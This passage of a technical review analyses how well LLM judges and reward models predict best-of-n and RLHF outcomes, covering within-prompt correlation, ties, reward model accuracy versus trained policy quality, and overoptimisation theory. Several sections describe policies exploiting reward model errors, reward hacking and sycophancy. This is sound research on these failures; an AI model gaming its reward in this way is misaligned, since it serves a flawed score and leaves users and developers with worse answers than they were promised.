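The overall correlation is misleading because a judge can score well on it just by separating easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose the three answers to an easy prompt are worth 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and those to a hard prompt are worth 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. A judge that gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy prompt and 0.3 to every answer to the hard one has an overall correlation of 0.99. Yet its scores are useless for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

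To separate the two kinds of agreement, Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The within-prompt correlation, which compares only the deviations, was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is therefore

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

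The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, which makes the second term only 0.06, so the other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. A judge that agreed as well about prompts but couldn't tell apart answers to the same prompt would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
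|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It still ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, while the within-prompt correlation swapped two of them. A team that only wanted to pick one of these judges could have used the overall correlation, but would have overestimated how much the judge would help.

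Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, and Landesberg explains why with a simple model. In it, the quality of answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, and the judge's score combines quality with random noise and has a correlation of ρ with quality. If quality and score each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an answer with score s has an expected quality of ρs. The expected quality of the highest-scoring answer is then ρ times that of the best answer, so recovery equals ρ.

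The recovery rate can also be misleadingly high if the test includes unrealistic answers. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original answers apart. The answers in a test should therefore be as similar to each other as those the system will choose from in actual use.

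### Ties and direct comparisons

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest score, and the system then has to choose among them at random. If only one answer is best, the system picks it from such a tie at most half the time.

Calibration cannot solve this problem, because any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the ties. When Landesberg calibrated the five other judges in this way, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

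A more promising remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs.

| Method | Ties | Recovery in best-of-two |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied but the labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison almost always produced a choice, and 78.5% of the choices were right, so the judge could often tell the answers apart even when it scored them equally. The recovery figures are somewhat too high for both methods because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

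The evidence for best-of-four is weaker. Combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but only about one prompt in the data set had all six comparisons that four answers require. Landesberg then ran smaller tests with every comparison, and direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is so far from the 21.0% in the main test that the two tests are clearly not comparable.

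Another way to break ties is to score each answer five times and take the average. On 500 prompts, this reduced ties at the top from 99% to 29%, but raised the share of correct choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Ties are therefore only part of the problem, since a judge can break them and still score a wrong answer highest.

A system could also send some prompts to a stronger judge. The expected gain is the chance that the first judge is wrong times the loss if it is. The gap between the top two scores was almost useless for choosing which prompts to send, partly because it was nearly always zero. Asking the first judge for a range around each score worked better. When the stronger judge could handle a quarter of the prompts, sending those with the widest ranges captured 26% of the possible gain over sending prompts at random, compared with 5% when using the gap between scores.

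### Where the reference labels come from

All the figures from the main test depend on the stored labels, which Landesberg acknowledges are only proxies for true quality. The labels seem to come from a data set described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which has nearly the same number of Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five kinds of answer. That data set's labels are scores from GPT-5, not human votes. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) also reports that GPT-5 produced the labels in a public sample of this data.

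If so, a recovery of 21% means that the judge captured 21% of the possible gain in GPT-5's scores, which may differ from the gain to users. The judge in the main test was supposedly the same version of GPT-5 that produced the labels. Such weak agreement between two sets of scores from the same model would be surprising, so the instructions for the two sets may have differed a great deal, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. GPT-5.2's much higher recovery could partly reflect its similarity to the model that produced the labels.

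A test on maths problems avoids this difficulty because the answers are objectively right or wrong. On 512 problems, Landesberg found an overall correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%. The gap between the correlations was smaller, as expected when only 30% of the variance in correctness is between prompts. So AI-written labels don't fully explain the low recovery, though the exact figures for open-ended questions remain uncertain.

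The labels in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues have a similar weakness. GPT-4's preferences matched those of human annotators on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of a sample of harmlessness pairs. The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often, though, especially about helpfulness.

### When overall agreement is the right measure

According to Landesberg, overall correlation is often appropriate for comparing models across many prompts. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the old one needs only their average quality, and random errors on individual answers largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. Errors don't average out this way in best-of-n, because each user gets one chosen answer. Overall agreement also makes sense if a system applies one quality threshold to answers from many prompts, since differences between prompts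 then affect the decisions.

Landesberg and Narayan show how well averages can work. They used GPT-5 labels on 5% of the answers to calibrate a cheaper judge's scores, then compared five models by their average calibrated scores. This ordered 99% of model pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer.

But averaging does not remove bias. If a judge overrates long answers, a wordy model will score too high no matter how many prompts the developer uses. In the same study, the calibrated scores overestimated a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking a small labelled sample from each model. This is a more direct check than overall correlation, which can be high just because the judge's scores reflect which prompts are hard, and that doesn't help to compare two models that answer the same prompts.

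Sood suggests estimating how often one model's answer beats the other's, because judges seem better at ranking answers than at giving them meaningful scores. Ties remain a problem when the models are similar. In the public sample, 12 of 14 prompts ended in ties when the judge compared two nearly identical models, but only 2 of 20 did when one model was deliberately unhelpful.

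## How well reward model accuracy predicts the trained policy

Best-of-n selects among a policy's answers without changing the policy. Developers who instead train the policy on a reward model's scores find out how good the reward model was only after training. In *RewardBench 2*, each training run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, whereas the benchmark itself takes about eight minutes for a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model. Developers would therefore like to predict the result of training from accuracy on a fixed test set.

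Researchers have tested whether reward model accuracy predicts policy quality by training several policies that differ only in the reward model, then correlating each reward model's accuracy with the quality of its policy. The main correlations are positive but range from 0.22 to 0.77, and each is based on fewer than 20 reward models.

### Measuring policy regret

Policy regret is the true reward that a developer loses by training on an imperfect reward model instead of the true reward. Nobody can calculate it exactly for human preferences, because no program computes the true reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) therefore used reward models in place of the true reward. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and then used each model as the true reward for the other nine, which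 gave 90 pairs.

For each pair, they calculated

$$\text{normalised drop ratio} = \frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the imperfect reward model, and π* is the policy trained on the true reward with the same settings. If these three policies have average true rewards of 2.0, 4.1 and 5.0, the ratio is 2.1/3.0, or 0.7.

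Wen and colleagues treat this ratio as a measure of regret, but it rises as the policy improves. A ratio of 1 means that the policy trained on the imperfect reward model did as well as π*, and a ratio of 0 means that training brought no improvement. Regret, as a share of the possible gain, is one minus the ratio. So when they report a positive correlation between accuracy and regret, they mean that more accurate reward models led to better policies. The ratio has the same form as the recovery rate for best-of-n, but it can exceed 1 because π* is not necessarily the best possible policy.

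They tested both best-of-n, with 1,280 answers per prompt, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each step.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Average reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The second row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of the nine reward models. The reciprocal rank is 1 if that choice leads to the best policy, 1/2 if it leads to the second best, and so on. Picking at random would average 0.31. Picking by accuracy is therefore much better than picking at random, but it often misses the reward model that leads to the best policy.

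The rank correlation for PPO is not very stable. The main experiment left out the penalty that developers often add for drifting from the starting policy. When Wen and colleagues varied this penalty, the correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. The 0.48 seems to come from the same setting that gave 0.61 in the main experiment, so a difference of 0.1 between two settings may mean little.

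Flipping labels also favors accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models then differ mainly in how noisy they are. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different amounts of data, accuracy predicted the best-of-n results less well than it did for reward models of different sizes. They suspect that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar.

Reward models with similar accuracy could also lead to different results as best-of-n selected from more answers. When one reward model was treated as the truth, the true reward hardly fell as imperfect reward models selected from more and more answers. When another was treated as the truth, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect reward models, including some with similar accuracy to those in the first case. This is overoptimisation, in which the imperfect reward model's score keeps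 rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

### Weak reward models and decent ones

The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. *RewardBench 2*, from 2025, used real training data and standard tests of the trained policy. It used PPO to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The best-of-16 scores below come from a different set of tasks, so they are not comparable with the PPO scores.

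| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but with flipped training labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

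Accuracy clearly identifies the bad reward models. The three with flipped labels have the lowest benchmark scores, and one of them made the policy much worse. But among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points and the trained policies by only 1.2. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three reward models with flipped labels. For best-of-16 with the same 14 reward models, it is 0.66. A correlation can therefore depend more on which reward models the researchers included than on how well accuracy predicts the result. A developer choosing among reputable reward models has already excluded the very bad ones, so the negative correlation is more relevant to that choice, although it depends heavily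 on the reward models from a different lineage.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than the most accurate ones do. They trained reward models for 2 to 5,730 steps, which gave accuracies between 44% and 77%, and then used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions. The language models trained with moderately accurate reward models gave the best answers, whether the goal was relevance, factuality or completeness.

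This is thin evidence for a general rule. Other reward models judged the trained policies, and their accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were barely higher than those of the best reward models used in training. Chen and colleagues also looked for the best result among many combinations of reward model and training time, and with such noisy judges, that result may be partly luck. They acknowledge using one data set, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. The nine similar runs in *RewardBench 2* suggest that extra accuracy stops helping above a certain level, but they don't show that it does harm.

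### Reward models from a different lineage

The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16, yet they were among the worst for PPO. The top scorer, at 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while the reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1.

The gap appeared even though the lineages were fairly close. The researchers built these three reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the Tulu policy but had different later training. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Reward models from the policy's own lineage but trained on different prompts from those in the PPO runs also did worse, though by less.

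This effect is large, and accuracy on a general benchmark cannot reveal it. Four other accuracy tests showed the same pattern, so it is not peculiar to this benchmark. But the evidence comes from only three reward models, all built on the same Llama model, so it is unclear how much lineage matters for other combinations. *RewardBench 2* recommends that developers not use a high-scoring reward model directly, but train a new one with the same data and method, starting from a model related to the policy.

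### Which measures tracked human votes

Programs judged the trained policies in both of these experiments, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used people in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine popular reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where users compared answers without knowing which model produced them. They collected 12,190 votes in six days.

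The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model generated 16 answers. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and a random lower-ranked one became the rejected answer.

The best trained model had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

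Frick and colleagues then checked which measures of the reward models predicted these scores. Pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes predicted them best. Agreement between a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots and the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the results of training. This makes sense because DPO depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and errors in these comparisons can cancel out in a ranking of chatbots.

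Frick and colleagues also measured how good the reward model's choice was in best-of-32 on problems with checkable answers. This measure is closer to a real decision than pairwise accuracy, but it was worse at predicting the trained policy's performance. They suggest that it may matter more for training methods with a greater risk of overoptimisation. A measure based on one decision can therefore be a poor guide to another, and a worse one than ordinary accuracy.

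The best overall correlation was 0.77. Using a reward model's accuracy on its weakest prompt categories raised it to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area, but with nine reward models, this increase is far too small to support that. They also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and subject, so the best correlation would probably be lower in a new experiment.

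Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. The researchers had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little, which can easily make an otherwise useful measure uninformative.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before naming the better answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) reports two such models with almost the same accuracy on three test sets. On HelpSteer3, for example, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B 74.7%. But when each was used to train a copy of the same policy, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even though its reward kept rising.

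A reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and a reward model correctly chooses the more sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements may learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic. On HelpSteer3, the reasons for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

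Lai and colleagues therefore propose a fidelity score, the share of pairs for which the model gives both the right choice and the right reasons. RRM-32B scores 30.6% and Qwen3-14B scores 44.5%. The researchers report that the fidelity score has a correlation of 0.95 with the results of training, compared with 0.37 for accuracy.

They name seven reward models but do not give the number behind these figures. Five of the six published correlations can be reproduced with seven reward models if the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8, close to the untrained policy's 53.9. The table compares the published correlations with those calculated from the paper's scores for the other six reward models.

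| Test set | Accuracy, published | Fidelity, published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE (the human votes of Frick and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of fidelity's advantage over accuracy comes from a single reward model, RRM-32B. The fidelity score still does better when that model is excluded, but six reward models are too few to be confident about the remaining difference. RRM-32B still matters, because a developer would want a test to catch a reward model like it, and accuracy missed it. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail badly in one case, but not that it usually predicts poorly.

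The fidelity score also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. Its judgements agreed well with human ones, but on a sample of only 53 cases. Lai and colleagues trained four of the seven reward models themselves, two of them specifically to give matching reasons. The score works only for reward models that give reasons.

### How many reward models each correlation rests on

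*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also has a small sample, of six reward models. Its test has 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are good in general but only one suits a particular user. The study used the six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO, and an AI judge checked whether the resulting answers met each user's wishes. The rank correlation between accuracy on the test and the judge's results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two existing tests of personal preferences, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

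The correlation for Ma and colleagues' own test is weak by any usual standard, though they call it strong. With six reward models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking can change the rank correlation by up to 0.29, more than the difference between 0.14 and 0.37. They argue that the rankings are reliable because they measured each reward model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs in each subject area. That helps show how accurate these six are, but not whether accuracy would predict the results for other reward models.

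The table gives the main number from each experiment. Some are rank correlations and others are ordinary correlations, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
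| *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-n | 113 | 0.87 |
| *RewardBench 2* | PPO | 17 | 0.72 |
| Lai and colleagues | PPO | 7 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-n | 6 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 |

Only the figure from 113 reward models is precise. Its standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, compared with about 0.2 to 0.95 for the 0.77 from nine reward models and about −0.5 to 0.9 for the 0.37 from seven. The last two results are therefore compatible, although one paper presents accuracy as the best predictor and the other as a poor one. The 90 pairs of Wen and colleagues all come from the same ten reward models, so they are not independent observations either.

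Even so, accuracy is useful. Every correlation in the table is positive, and accuracy works well for best-of-n and for ruling out bad reward models before training. It is much less reliable for choosing among decent ones. A developer could use accuracy to narrow a long list to a few candidates from the policy's lineage, then do a short training run with each. That would cost far more than a benchmark, but it would measure the trained policy, which is what the developer cares about.

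### The design of the test set

Two accuracy figures for the same reward model can differ in how well they predict training results, because the test sets contain different prompts and answers. Wen and colleagues compared several measures using five answers per prompt, and most performed about the same. For best-of-n, ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the result, and the other measures that compare scores or rankings had correlations between 0.65 and 0.68. Calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17.

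The choice of prompts mattered much more. The table shows how well accuracy on one subject predicted the best-of-n result on the same subject or another.

| Result on | Accuracy on maths prompts | Accuracy on coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Coding | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A developer who wants to select maths answers gains more from testing on maths prompts than from replacing accuracy with a more sophisticated measure. This advantage did not extend to PPO, where accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the result on maths. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during training.

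The choice of test answers also matters. For best-of-n, the most useful pairs compare a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compare a very good answer with a middling one, perhaps because training pushes the policy towards better answers, which the reward model then has to tell apart. Testing on the policy's own answers did not consistently help.

Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Part of this improvement comes from having more data, but when the total number of answers was fixed, having more answers per prompt was still generally better than having more prompts. This advantage shrank as the test set grew. For PPO, it also largely disappeared when the researchers fixed the number of human comparisons instead, since ranking five answers takes more comparisons than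 ranking two.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) also favours comparing one correct solution with several wrong ones. Scores on its benchmark, RewardMATH, which uses this comparison, correlated strongly with the quality of the trained policies, whereas RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reached similar conclusions by looking for test designs that predict overoptimisation. They recommend making many comparisons across a wide range of answers, with good and bad answers that differ as little as possible except in correctness. If the correct answers are also longer, for example, a reward model can pass the test by preferring longer answers, and a policy can then raise its reward by writing more.

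Their third recommendation is to collect answers from a variety of models, and *RewardBench 2* provides another reason to do so. On 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did. If all the answers in a test come from one model, reward models related to it may therefore get scores that don't reflect their general quality.

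Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimisation. When a benchmark's correlation with overoptimisation became extremely high, its correlation with some measures of the policy's actual performance fell. A reward model that is hard to exploit may still do little to improve the policy, so a developer who selects only for resistance to overoptimisation could end up with one that is safe but unhelpful.

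## Why reward models with equal accuracy produce different policies

Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answers, but training changes which answers the policy gives. Some of a reward model's errors become common during training and others stop mattering, so two reward models with the same number of errors can produce very different policies. The reward models can also differ in how far apart they score good and bad answers, which accuracy does not measure.

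### How training makes a rare error common

The penalty for drifting from the starting policy is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the policy now always gives an answer that used to appear once in 10,000 samples, it is log 10,000, or 9.2.

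When training maximises the average score minus KL/η, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)}$$

where r(y) is the score and η is the strength of optimisation. A weak penalty means a large η.

Suppose ordinary answers are worth 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. One bad answer, which makes up 0.01% of the policy's samples, is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 1. A test set of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of not containing this answer.

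| Strength η | Share of the bad answer | Average score | Average true reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.2 |

The bad answer makes up more than half of the samples once η reaches 18.4. If it were 100 times rarer, that threshold would rise only to 27.6, because the exponential quickly makes up for a low starting probability. Real training offers some protection, since it can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. A run that draws 1,000 answers would probably never find the bad one, but a run that draws a million would find it about 100 times.

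Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved a bound on the regret of the trained policy, counting the KL penalty as part of the goal:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\eta}{2}\times C \times \text{variance of the reward model's error}$$

The variance is measured on the answers that people have labelled. Training on the reward model, or on a mixture of its scores and the true reward, makes some answers more common than they were among the labelled answers. C is the largest factor by which either kind of training increases any answer's frequency.

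In the example, the variance is 0.0001. At η = 2, C is 2.7 and regret is at most 0.0003. At η = 20, C is about 6,900 and the bound is 6.9, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The actual regret there is 0.63. So a low average error ensures low regret only if the KL penalty is strong enough to keep C small.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a related bound on the gap between the average score and the average true reward. The gap is at most the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data, multiplied by the root-mean-square of π/π₀ on the same data. If the data come from the starting policy and the trained policy always gives the bad answer, the two factors are 0.01 and 100. Their product, 1, equals the gap in the example, so average error alone cannot give a better guarantee.

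Labelling more of the starting policy's answers is an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose there are 100 different bad answers, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A developer would have to sample about 76,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing them all. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead train a policy on the flawed reward model, then sample from it with extra weight on its less probable answers. In their simplified model, about 1,500 labels are enough if optimisation is strong. People label these answers, and the developer corrects the reward model before the real training starts. In tests on clinical notes and sycophancy, this method reduced reward hacking, but labelling the starting policy's answers did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the flawed one, which developers usually can't check.

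### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation, but measuring it with human labels was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

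With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. According to the first formula, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL at which it peaked. According to the second, this happens at about 7.4 times the peak KL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

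In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the policy's gold score at a given KL. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. KL also isn't a common scale across methods, because reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons did about equally well in best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. This seems to favour ordinary evaluation, though they call the evidence weak. The result is also what one would expect if models of the same design, trained on the same kind of data, make similar kinds of errors, which reward models from different developers may not do.

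### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which errors do the most damage. They express each answer's true reward as its percentile among the starting policy's answers, so that the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model may put the answers in the wrong order, but its scores are spread evenly too. The KL divergence is then the same for every such reward model, and the average true reward after training is

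$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{\eta u}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{\eta u}\,du}$$

where g(u) is the true percentile of the answers that the reward model puts at percentile u. The factor e^{ηu} gives the most weight to the answers with the highest scores. At η = 1, the top tenth gets 15% of the weight. At η = 10, it gets 63%.

The table applies this formula to three reward models.

| Reward model | Pairs right | Reward at η = 1 | η = 10 | η = 20 | η = 100 |
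|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the worst 30% of answers | 91% | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the best 30% | 91% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ranks the best 10% correctly, reverses the rest | 19% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The first two reward models have the same accuracy and perform equally well at η = 1, but beyond that the second shows overoptimisation while the first keeps improving. The third ranks four out of five pairs incorrectly, yet it beats the second at η = 20, where the KL divergence is only 2. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that ranking a small top share correctly is enough for a nearly optimal result at moderate KL divergence.

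The researchers tested the idea with rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by looking for differences between pairs of answers. The pairs came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a varied set of strong models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics. The win rates below are against the stronger Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

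| Rubrics refined with | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 great and varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

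In the most informative comparison, rubrics written from one great pair of answers were less accurate on weak answers than rubrics written from one good pair, but more accurate on strong answers, and they produced a better policy in all three subjects. (Ties count as errors, so accuracy can be below 50%.) The best policies came from the rubrics with the second-highest accuracy on strong answers, but with 1,000 test prompts the gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have rated them.

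In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their performance for much longer.

### Errors with heavy tails

In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the scores are evenly spread, so a rare answer at the top scores only slightly higher than the next one. Real reward models might give a few answers enormous scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how much a KL penalty helps in that case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

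A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a policy gives answers with scores above t a total probability of 1/t, which raises its average score by at least 1. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for two starting distributions.

| Cutoff t | Heavy tail: probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ | Light tail: probability of exceeding t is e^(−t) |
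|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the light tail, a gain of 1 takes a KL of at least 0.31, but with the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that with any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the high scores are due to errors, such a policy may be no better than the starting one. The theorem does not show that training would find such a policy.

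They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. This failure may explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored random text and 16,000 answers from a chat model, and searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The results mostly pointed to light tails. For one reward model, a policy that used the best input from the search 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13. A better search might find inputs with higher scores. Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the range of the score, as rubrics do, but a limit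 does not prevent the takeover in the first example, where no score was above 1.

### Correct rankings with nearly equal scores

Even a reward model with no ranking errors can lead to slow training. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three answers. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the answers correctly. Training increases an answer's probability according to how far its score is above the average, so the first push towards the best answer is 50 times weaker with the second reward model.

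In the general theorem by Razin and colleagues, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

$$(\text{average variance of the scores})^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is taken over the starting policy's answers to each prompt. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on the training time is ten times larger.

Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix the problem in the example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by dividing the true rewards by 1,000 on half the prompts. The sixth model ranks all the answers correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the answers to each of those prompts.

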